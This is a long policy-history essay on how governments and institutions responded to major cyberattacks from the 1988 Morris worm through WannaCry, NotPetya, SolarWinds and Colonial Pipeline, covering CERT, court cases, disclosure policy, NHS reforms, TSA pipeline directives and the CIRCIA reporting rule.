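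DARPA (1988) presented CERT as a prototype for other groups of computer users. Its Coordination Center had a staff of five, with more than 100 outside specialists on call. It would put experts in touch with one another during an attack and collect information about flaws and repairs. But GAO noted that CERT had no authority. It could recommend that a company repair a flaw or that a university install the repair, and either could ignore the recommendation.

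This was unusually fast, and it seems to contradict Kingdon's view that a solution generally has to exist before the event that makes it popular, since Scherlis's proposal was only days old. But the proposal needed no new law, DARPA could pay for it, and it put no obligations on anyone. It also gave a permanent office to an informal network of experts that had just shown it could do the job. Kingdon's long period of preparation is probably more necessary when a proposal needs a majority in Congress or when someone has to bear the cost.

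DARPA expected to fund CERT for three to five years, until users valued it enough to support it in other ways, and Claims Journal reported that the team was still operating in 2015. Other organizations quickly copied it. The Department of Energy began setting up its own center in February 1989, and the National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams* describes a "flurry" of such efforts after the worm. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) traces the emergence of incident response as a profession up to 2005.

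### The repairs that did not happen

The sendmail and fingerd repairs made systems more secure, as did the new passwords that some sites required. But more than a month after the worm, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws. Some preferred to wait for their next regular release, which could take six to nine months. One large vendor told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 different patches for its various machines, each of which had to be tested for new flaws. It said distribution could cost millions of dollars.

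Customers were slow too. Many system managers were researchers who did the job part-time, and some sites did not know who their system managers were.

In November and December 1988, intruders broke into several sites through a flaw in FTPD, a program for transferring files. Berkeley had sent out a repair in October, before the worm, but other vendors had not. Lawrence Livermore, which the worm had just hit, repaired its machines that ran Berkeley's software but had to wait for another vendor to repair the rest. Mitre, a research corporation, had installed Berkeley's repair on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. A response team could have warned both organizations, but it could not have made Livermore's vendor work faster.

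In its report of June 12, 1989, GAO proposed a "focal point" for internet security. The president's science adviser would bring together the agencies that paid for the research networks, and the group would set security policy for the whole internet, including how to handle software repairs. The report responded to a request that Edward Markey, who chaired the House telecommunications subcommittee, had made on October 14, 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm. At a subcommittee hearing in July 1989, a GAO director testified that security had improved since the attack, but *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the network remained vulnerable.

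The White House science office did not intend to follow the recommendation. GAO now lists it as "Closed – Not Implemented", with a note that any action would depend on a bill to create a faster national research network, which Congress had not yet acted on. GAO had wanted the focal point to become part of that network. Its recommendations aimed to make the growing internet safer, not to slow its growth.

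### United States v. Morris

GAO was also unsure whether the government could convict anyone. No federal law specifically covered viruses. The closest was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization and cause at least $1,000 in losses by damaging information or blocking authorized use. Prosecutors had never used it in a virus case, and Congress had not defined "access". GAO wondered whether a program counted as unauthorized access if it arrived by email, which was a permitted way in.

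A jury convicted Morris, and the trial court entered its judgment in May 1990. The court sentenced him to three years of probation rather than prison, with 400 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. He appealed on two grounds.

Morris first argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The law's wording was ambiguous because "intentionally" appears once, before the words about access, but could also apply to the later words about damage. The Second Circuit compared it with the 1984 version, which had "knowingly" before both parts. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the part about access. The court concluded that only the access has to be intentional.

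Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he had, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to send email to others. The judges replied that he had used flaws in sendmail and fingerd to enter machines where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look people up. The worm had also guessed passwords. The court upheld his conviction in 1991.

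The ruling rejected an excuse that many people would find natural, that the program did far more harm than its author expected. Because Morris plainly intended the access, the ruling did not decide who is responsible when nobody intended it.

### Why software makers and network operators got no new duties

The person who released the worm was prosecuted and punished under an existing law. When GAO published its report, two bills on computer viruses were pending in the House, H.R. 55 and H.R. 287. Both would have created new crimes and allowed victims to sue the offender. As GAO described them, neither would have required a software company to repair a known flaw or a network operator to meet a security standard.

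Some contemporaries wanted software makers to take more responsibility for security. In the fall of 1988, DARPA asked for a broad study of computer security, which became the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). Its committee of 16 researchers and industry experts concluded that the market was not improving security fast enough to keep up with the threats. Its proposals included having vendors ship systems with security features turned on and creating a set of generally accepted security principles, comparable to accounting standards, that customers and courts could use to judge products.

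The committee made its strongest proposal in the National Academies chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. Software licenses typically disclaimed almost all responsibility, so customers bore the cost when a product failed. The committee thought the industry was mature enough that its "total insulation" from those costs was no longer justified. It asked Congress only to review whether a federal law was necessary and how much of the risk should move from users to vendors. The committee called regulation "a policy option of last resort" in the United States and considered a full treatment of it outside the scope of the study.

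The committee also took the objections seriously. All complex software contains errors, so liability for every error would be unfair even to careful companies. Liability might also scare off investors and slow an industry whose customers benefited from frequent new products. The committee therefore proposed shifting only part of the risk and using the security principles to define reasonable care.

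These ideas do not seem to have been defeated in open debate, so any explanation of why they failed is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that customers were not demanding security, which vendors told the committee was hard to sell. The committee also observed that danger to human life had historically been a better argument for regulation than economic loss. The worm had killed nobody and destroyed nothing, and its author was an obvious person to blame.

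The study's timing probably hurt it too. It was first printed in December 1990, 25 months after the worm, when CERT was already running and a jury had convicted Morris. The committee's main recommendation was also voluntary, a private, nonprofit Information Security Foundation that would write the principles and evaluate products. The National Research Council warned that government regulation might follow if industry did not make such an effort.

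The obstacle to imposing duties on network operators was different, since the government would largely have been regulating itself and the institutions it funded. Five federal agencies ran the main research networks, together with universities and regional groups. Each site set its own level of security, and a DARPA official told GAO that this decentralization had given the internet the flexibility to grow. The focal point GAO proposed was the closest thing to an authority over operators, but the White House declined to create it.

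Operators and vendors got advice instead. In November 1991, *Guidelines for the Secure Operation of the Internet* (Pethia, Crocker and Fraser, 1991) stated that vendors were responsible for providing sound systems with adequate security. CERT staff helped write the guidelines, but they were voluntary and were not even a technical standard. About a decade later, Marjory Blumenthal, who had been staff director of the original study, and Herb Lin reviewed the Council's work on security. According to eWeek, they again asked policymakers to consider making vendors and operators more liable for breaches, and judged that the country had become less able and willing to deal with the threat, relative to its size.

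## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

Nearly thirty years after the Morris worm, two programs spread across the internet in the destructive way computer experts had described to GAO in 1989. WannaCry appeared on May 12, 2017. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. NotPetya followed on June 27 and looked like ransomware, but paying could not bring the files back. Both used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about for years, and Microsoft had released a fix before either attack began.

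### The flaw and the leak

The NSA had built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing and could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. The agency used it for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), and thought the flaw so dangerous that it considered telling Microsoft. It told Microsoft only after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool, as International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reported. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

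The flaw was therefore no longer a zero-day when the attacks began. Organizations had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya. If Halstead and Righetti are right about how slowly people install updates, WannaCry arrived while some fairly careful organizations were still installing theirs.

The NSA's years of secrecy probably still made the damage worse. Microsoft stopped routinely patching Windows XP, an older version, in April 2014. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it began exploiting it, XP users would have received a routine patch, and everyone would have had years to install it. Microsoft issued an XP patch only after the WannaCry attack.

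### WannaCry in England's hospitals

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address on the evening of the first day, so machines that caught the worm later kept working. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. International Business Times reported more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries.

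The attackers had not singled out the National Health Service (NHS), but the National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice in time. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

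Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer lost their appointments. No NHS organization reported that a patient had come to harm.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran the older Windows XP. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and trusts depended on the manufacturers to update them. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about the patch on March 17 and April 28, but nobody had a formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also inspected the security of 88 trusts. All 88 failed, but it could not order them to fix anything, just as CERT could only make recommendations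 in 1988.

The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Staff reported the attack to various national bodies and the police, then shared information over WhatsApp because much of the email was down. Sites that disconnected from the network during the Morris worm had also lost email.

The National Audit Office could not put a price on the attack because the department did not know the cost. *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Social Care 17 months after the attack, gave a rough estimate of £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support. For lost care, the department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of a week's work. For support during the attack, it assumed that each of the 80 trusts had needed one specialist for five days, at a total cost of about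 £0.5 million. The other £72 million, nearly four-fifths of the total estimate, was for the recovery. The department based that figure on the size of each organization and the severity of its disruption, and had only a few anecdotal reports of actual costs.

### NotPetya and the $10 billion estimate

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how NotPetya, an attack by Russian military intelligence on Ukraine, spread far beyond the country. The attackers hid it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

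NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter unpatched machines on a company's network. It then used a second tool, Mimikatz, to extract administrators' passwords from those machines' memory, and logged in to other machines with them, including patched ones. A company could therefore lose its network because of a single unpatched machine. The ransom demand was a disguise, since the attackers had not designed the program to keep track of the codes that would unlock the files.

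Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It handled most of its cargo manually in the meantime and lost about $300 million. The American drug company Merck put its costs for 2017 at about $670 million. The attack interrupted its manufacturing and left it unable to supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

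The total damage is usually estimated at $10 billion, a figure that Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats without explaining. People generally trace it to a White House assessment, but the government did not publish a calculation, so outsiders cannot tell which losses the figure includes.

Crosignani and colleagues provide a partial check on the $10 billion figure. They count about $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large public companies. They then compare the profits of those companies' customers with the profits of similar firms, and estimate that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion is close to $10 billion, but probably by coincidence. None of the eight companies is in Ukraine, where NotPetya hit hardest, and the study also leaves out private firms, government agencies and hospitals. The estimate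 for customers is also unstable, since an earlier version of the study put it at $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The damage was very likely in the billions, but $10 billion should not be treated as a measurement.

### Naming the attackers, and what it did to insurance

The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. In February 2018 the UK and then the US blamed Russia for NotPetya and vaguely threatened retaliation, as Fortune (2018) reported. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

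In March 2018, the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency, which had been under US sanctions since 2016. That September, it sanctioned a North Korean programmer and the company that employed him, partly over WannaCry. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, and the targets included organizations it linked to each attack. These measures may have deterred some people, though that would be hard to show, and they did not require anyone to repair computers.

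The attribution to Russia also led some insurers to refuse NotPetya claims, because property insurance commonly excludes acts of war. Mondelez, the American snack company, sued its insurer Zurich in 2018 over a claim of about $100 million, and the two settled in 2022. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, about twice the cost it had reported for 2017. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021 and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, reasoning that the exclusion covered military action, not an attack on civilian accounting software. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could decide the case.

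By then insurers had begun to rewrite their contracts. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Companies that must bear such losses themselves have more reason to harden their systems, but will have less money to recover with if an attack succeeds.

### The attempt to restrain the NSA

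Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put much of the blame on the American government for "stockpiling" software flaws that it could not keep safe. Fortune reported in 2017 that Smith compared the theft of EternalBlue to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. A hospital administrator could as easily have blamed the NSA, Microsoft, North Korea or a lack of money for new computers. As after the Columbine shooting, people could cite the same event to argue for several different remedies.

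Five days after WannaCry began, Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which SecurityWeek described as partial support for Smith. When an American agency finds a software flaw, officials decide whether to tell the software maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. At the time, they did this under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an Obama administration policy, by weighing the flaw's intelligence value against the risk to the public. FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017) explains that the bill would have revised the policy, made it law and put a board led by the Department of Homeland Security in charge.

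The bill failed even though it came soon after a disaster, had sponsors from both parties and could build on an existing policy. The House version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017), and ProPublica's *S.1157* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate version after the day it was introduced.

One likely reason is that the White House met some of the demand itself. On November 15, 2017, it published a 14-page charter for the process after months of review by officials (Henderson, 2017, *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*). National Law Review's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) attributes the release to criticism over attacks that had reportedly used secret flaws, and to general calls for transparency. So the attacks probably led to more openness. But a charter is weaker than a law, because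 a later administration can change it without asking Congress.

The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, said the government eventually disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it detected. Critics including Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secrets, replied that the figure meant little, according to The Washington Times (2017). They had a point, since EternalBlue alone probably did more damage than hundreds of minor flaws could have.

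Congress later required annual reports. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 were later patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government did not reveal how many flaws it kept, so Joyce's percentage cannot be checked for that year.

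AI has reopened the argument over whether the NSA should keep software flaws secret. In *After the Flood*, an essay with Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) argues that the process must change because AI is about to uncover so many flaws. If a rival's model can find the same flaw within weeks, the NSA gains less by keeping it secret, and the public runs more risk.

### What the NHS did, and what it was doing already

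It would be easy to credit WannaCry with every NHS security reform after May 2017, but several had begun earlier.

| Area | Before WannaCry | After WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Reviews in July 2016 called for stronger standards, and the 2017–18 NHS contract included ten | The government formally responded to the reviews in July 2017 and launched a toolkit to track the standards in April 2018 |
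| Old software | A 2014 letter told trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP | A national deal in April 2018 included Windows 10 licenses |
| Checks on patching | No formal mechanism | National bodies began requiring confirmation on the day of the attack |
| Legal powers | The EU adopted its NIS Directive in July 2016 | UK regulations to apply it came into force in May 2018 |

The EU adopted the NIS Directive ten months before WannaCry and gave member countries until May 2018 to apply it. The directive required operators of essential services, including hospitals, to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. The resulting regulations gave the health department greater powers over trusts that did not secure their systems, roughly the powers that NHS Digital had lacked. This legal change, the most important one covered here, would have happened without WannaCry, although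 the attack may have made officials more eager to use the new powers.

The extra spending is easier to connect to the attack. The government had planned to invest £21 million in local NHS systems in 2017–18 but invested £61 million. It agreed another £150 million for the following three years, part of which paid for a new center to detect and respond to attacks. The Department of Health and Social Care expected national investment to exceed £250 million by 2021, nearly three times its estimate of WannaCry's cost.

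Evidence on how much safer this made hospitals is mixed. By the Sunday evening after the attack, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, so an emergency could speed up work that alerts had not. A year later, every trust but one had a board member responsible for cybersecurity. Trusts reported good progress on standards for staff and procedures but still struggled with the technical ones. The department asked all 130 trusts that had undergone a comprehensive inspection for plans to meet Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed security standard with a target date of June 2021, four years after the attack. The technical results are the better measure of safety because replacing a scanner is much harder than naming a responsible board member.

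Attention to WannaCry did at least last longer than the two years Birkland used to judge an event's effects. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing Cyber Resilience in Health and Care progress update 2019* (2019), the third report in its series, appeared 30 months after the attack.

Unpatched machines remained a problem elsewhere. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry interrupted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. In May 2019, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still showed up to 1.7 million devices vulnerable to the leaked tools. That month, *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool* (Shen, 2019) reported that many American public school systems had ignored the warning to patch. It also repeated a report, which security researchers later disputed, that EternalBlue had played a part in a ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore.

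After NotPetya, some companies made their supply chains more resilient without any government requiring it. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of the firms NotPetya hit became more likely to add alternative suppliers in the same industry and to drop the affected supplier. These changes make recovery quicker but don't prevent another worm.

### Whether large damage alone produces regulation

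NotPetya is a good test of the idea that governments will regulate once the damage is large enough. If the $10 billion figure is roughly right, NotPetya cost about 80 times as much as WannaCry cost the NHS. The NHS got new money, inspections and compliance checks after WannaCry, but in the two years after NotPetya the US Congress passed no law requiring software makers to build safer products or companies to patch known flaws.

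The two attacks came less than seven weeks apart and used the same flaw, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Europe also had less need for a new law because it had just adopted one. The $10 billion in damage was only about 0.01% of the world's economic output in 2017, so someone could reasonably argue that it was too small to force governments to act. A trillion-dollar loss might still do so, but the case is evidence against expecting billions to be enough.

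The total damage seems to have mattered less than who suffered it and who could respond. WannaCry's victims in England belonged to one public service, whose patients noticed at once and whose ministers had to answer for it. The ministers also had a set of standards ready, as Kingdon's theory would predict. NotPetya's largest reported losses were spread across companies in several countries. Those companies could blame Russia, and their governments could respond with sanctions, which put no new costs on voters or the software industry.

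The PATCH Act is the most discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that an AI incident will lead to limits on AI development. Most of the other responses tried to punish the attackers or improve the victims' defenses. The bill would have constrained the people who built the dangerous tool, but Congress did not pass it, even though the tool's theft had contributed to two worldwide attacks. The United States did adopt new cybersecurity rules in 2021, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, but those rules also focused on defense.

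## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline in 2020 and 2021

The strongest American regulatory response to cyber incidents followed two attacks that had little in common. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian spies hid inside widely used software for most of a year and read government email. In the Colonial Pipeline attack, criminals locked the pipeline company's office computers, and within days drivers across the Southeast were queuing for gasoline. Neither attack killed anyone or destroyed data on NotPetya's scale. Yet within 15 months of the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, the two had helped produce an executive order on software security, the first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines, a board to investigate major incidents and a law on reporting them.

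### A campaign that almost nobody saw

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's own network in 2019. They later planted a program on the machines that built Orion updates, which inserted a back door, a hidden way for the hackers to enter. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine and began sending them to customers in March 2020. Prompt updating, which had protected organizations from WannaCry, gave these attackers a way in.

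Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an update containing a back door. On each machine it stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then quietly contacted the hackers, who chose which victims to pursue. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had exploited the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the customers exposed.

The tainted updates circulated for almost nine months before anyone raised the alarm. FireEye, a security firm, was one of the victims. In late 2020 its staff became suspicious when someone registered a new phone to an employee's account, and they eventually traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye announced its discovery in December. If it had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the spying might have gone on much longer.

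The SolarWinds campaign did not disrupt services for most Americans. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. But the United States also hacks foreign governments' computers to spy on them, so it was hard to present the campaign as something no country should do.

### A crime that everyone saw

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On April 29, 2021, criminals using ransomware from a group called DarkSide logged in to its network through an old remote-access account that required only a password, which they had. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, an employee found a ransom note, and in a little over an hour the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline.

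The attackers had reached Colonial's business systems, including billing, but not the controls that move fuel. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it did not know how far the attackers had gotten. It paid $4.4 million in bitcoin for a tool to unlock its files, but the tool was so slow that the company also relied on its backups. The pipeline restarted on May 12 and took several more days to return to normal. By then panic buying had helped empty thousands of gas stations. In June the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

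The Colonial Pipeline attack was close to a textbook example of what Birkland calls a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, it harmed a definable region, and officials and drivers learned of it at nearly the same time. Of these features, SolarWinds had only rarity. If only public alarm mattered, SolarWinds would have changed very little.

### The executive order was already in draft

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, the day the pipeline restarted, but the White House had started work on it months before the shutdown. In February, Anne Neuberger, who was leading the response to SolarWinds, told reporters that the administration was preparing about a dozen measures for an executive action. By late March, journalists had seen a draft that would have required software vendors to tell federal customers about breaches.

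The order's contents fit SolarWinds much better than Colonial. It told federal agencies to require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt their data and keep better records of activity on their networks. It also directed officials to write standards for secure software development that companies would have to meet to sell to the government. These measures placed no new duty on a private pipeline company like Colonial, with its forgotten remote-access account. The Colonial attack brought the order publicity and may have affected when it was signed. A hack of Microsoft email servers, revealed in March 2021, had already added to the pressure for the order.

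After the Morris worm, the National Research Council's committee looked for ways to make vendors bear more of the cost of insecure software. The 2021 order used the government's power to set conditions on what it buys, which did not need Congress. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect signed statements from vendors confirming that they followed the new development practices, and vendors began submitting a standard form in 2024.

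In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version of that requirement, in which officials would check the vendors' evidence. President Trump removed those additions in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the underlying instructions and left each agency to decide what to ask for, including whether to demand the statements at all.

### Pipeline rules within three weeks

The Colonial attack led directly to the pipeline rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Before 2021 it offered pipeline operators voluntary guidelines and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), did not track who adopted them. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its security, and its chief executive told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay.

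In 2018 two federal energy commissioners, one from each party, had already argued publicly for mandatory pipeline standards, and GAO had reported weaknesses in TSA's pipeline program. In May 2021 TSA used a power it already had to impose security requirements. *Surface Transportation* (Sherman, 2024), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, explains that a law passed in November 2001 lets the head of TSA impose such requirements immediately, without notice or public comment. A board of senior officials then has 30 days to approve or reject them.

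TSA issued the first pipeline directive on May 26, 2021, 19 days after the shutdown (DHS, *Ratification of Security Directive*). It required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, look for weaknesses in their systems and report incidents, at first within 12 hours. In July, TSA announced a second, more demanding directive (TSA, *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators*, 2021). It required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design.

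By December TSA was extending similar rules to railroads and airports, and Republican lawmakers complained that the agency had not consulted the industries enough (Insurance Journal, 2021). An agency that uses emergency powers to skip public comment is more likely to write a rule that does not suit the equipment. For instance, giving companies a few days to install every update might be sensible for office computers but impractical for a control system that has to run continuously. TSA later doubled the reporting time to 24 hours, and in July 2022 it announced a revision that let operators choose how to reach a required result (TSA, 2022).

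The directives have outlasted the administration that issued them, although each one expires after about a year unless TSA renews it. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide from the industrial security company Dragos, covers a version that took effect in May 2025, under Trump. In *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), published that January, TSA asked to keep collecting the required plans for up to three more years. It expected about 100 operators to spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, or roughly 800 each.

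TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but had not finalized it by June 2026, so pipelines were still operating under emergency measures five years after Colonial. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three TSA actions for the fiscal year, on identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers, but not the pipeline rule.

### The reporting law that is still waiting for its rule

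Both attacks showed the government how much it depended on victims choosing to report them. FireEye voluntarily disclosed the SolarWinds attack. Colonial told the FBI about the ransomware but did not contact the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is meant to warn other companies. CISA's acting director told senators that week that he doubted Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not brought it in.

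Congress had known about this gap for years. In 2012 the Senate blocked a broad cybersecurity bill after business groups objected, and Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech that October was partly an appeal to pass it. A commission that Congress created recommended a national reporting law in March 2020, nine months before FireEye's discovery. Members of both parties introduced reporting bills in 2021 but could not get one into that year's defense bill.

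The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed as part of a large spending law in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to both SolarWinds and Colonial, and says fears of Russian cyberattacks added urgency. Colonial was therefore only one cause of the law. SolarWinds probably did more to start the debate, and the invasion helped get the law passed.

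CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once CISA has finished a rule defining who must report and what counts as serious. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. It then expected to finish by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025), and later by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed meetings with industry in the spring.

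The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA invites other organizations to report voluntarily, much as it did before the law. Pipelines and railroads have a separate duty to report under TSA's directives.

Industry's main complaint is overlap. Three agencies within the Department of Homeland Security have written or proposed cybersecurity rules since 2021, and a company that moves fuel between ships and pipelines could fall under all three. The Congressional Research Service compares them:

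| Rule | Who has to comply | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Estimated cost to industry | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's rule under CIRCIA (as proposed) | About 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | $1.4 billion over 11 years | Under White House review from October |
| TSA's permanent rule (as proposed) | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | 24 hours | $2.14 billion over 10 years | Unfinished in June |
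| Coast Guard's maritime rule | US-flagged vessels, ports and offshore facilities with security plans | "Without delay" | $1.2 billion, period not given | In force since July 2025, with deadlines to July 2027 |

CISA's rule would cost the average organization about $400 a year, because it requires only reports. TSA's would cost the average operator around $730,000 a year, because most operators would have to run a full security program. Costs vary widely between companies, but these averages suggest that the reporting rule is difficult more because of how many businesses it covers than because of its price. Businesses in nearly every industry would have a reason to lobby for exemptions. The completed rule covers ships and ports, although the attack that did most to speed up such regulation was on a pipeline.

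The Trump administration has promised a lighter version of the rule. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting it into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A lighter rule could be an improvement, since the Congressional Research Service cites companies whose security staff spend up to half their time on compliance. It could also exempt some of the organizations whose reports would have revealed another attack like SolarWinds.

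### The review board and the case against SolarWinds

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board. Security experts had long wanted a cyber equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes what it learns. The new board was weaker because its 15 or so members were senior officials and industry executives with other full-time jobs, and they could not compel a company to hand over evidence.

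The order required the board to review SolarWinds first. But when the board started work in February 2022, the department assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, on the grounds that others had already studied SolarWinds. SolarWinds did more than any other incident to prompt the board's creation, but it never received the independent public account that the board was set up to provide.

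The Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was an April 2024 report on how Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service in 2023. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. About a month later, Microsoft announced that part of its executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals. The board's public finding of fault had influenced Microsoft without a new law, though the company had already started a security program and was also under pressure from customers.

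In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which left the board's inquiry into the Salt Typhoon telecom hacks unfinished. The administration could end the board's work with a single memo because an executive order had created the board and Congress had never established it in law.

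In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how well the company protected itself. The SEC also argued that SolarWinds' poor cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. That theory could have given the SEC a say in the security of every listed company, but in July 2024 a federal judge rejected it and dismissed most of the case. One fraud claim survived, about a statement on the company's website about its security practices. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again.

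The SEC had more success against four companies that had played down the effects of the SolarWinds hack on them. In October 2024 they agreed to pay about $7 million in total. The penalties, like the surviving fraud claim, concerned what companies had told investors, and nobody established in court that a software maker owes its customers a secure product.

### Whether security improved

Agencies have mostly measured compliance with the new requirements. In April 2024, GAO found that federal agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight tasks it examined from Executive Order 14028. An agency can complete such a task by publishing guidance, even if no network becomes harder to break into as a result.

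The Microsoft intrusion of 2023 is better evidence. The State Department noticed it about a month after it began, whereas the tainted Orion updates went unnoticed for nearly nine months. The department's staff had written their own alert, which relied on detailed activity records that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive plans. The executive order had pushed agencies to keep such records. But one fast detection could be luck, and the two intrusions worked very differently.

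There is less evidence for pipelines. Sherman testified that TSA had not developed measures of whether its work on internet-connected transport equipment was effective, and that its directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had hit Colonial. By November 2024, the department and TSA had carried out one of GAO's six recommendations in this area and part of another. In February 2024, American agencies had warned that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of transportation, energy and water companies, apparently so that they could cause disruption in a future crisis.

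Still, the directives probably made pipelines somewhat safer. About 100 operators now have to submit their security plans for approval, test their response to an attack every year and let TSA inspect their records. Someone at each company also has to be responsible for old remote-access accounts. But nobody has published a before-and-after comparison, and attacks that stop a major pipeline are too rare for a few years without one to prove much.

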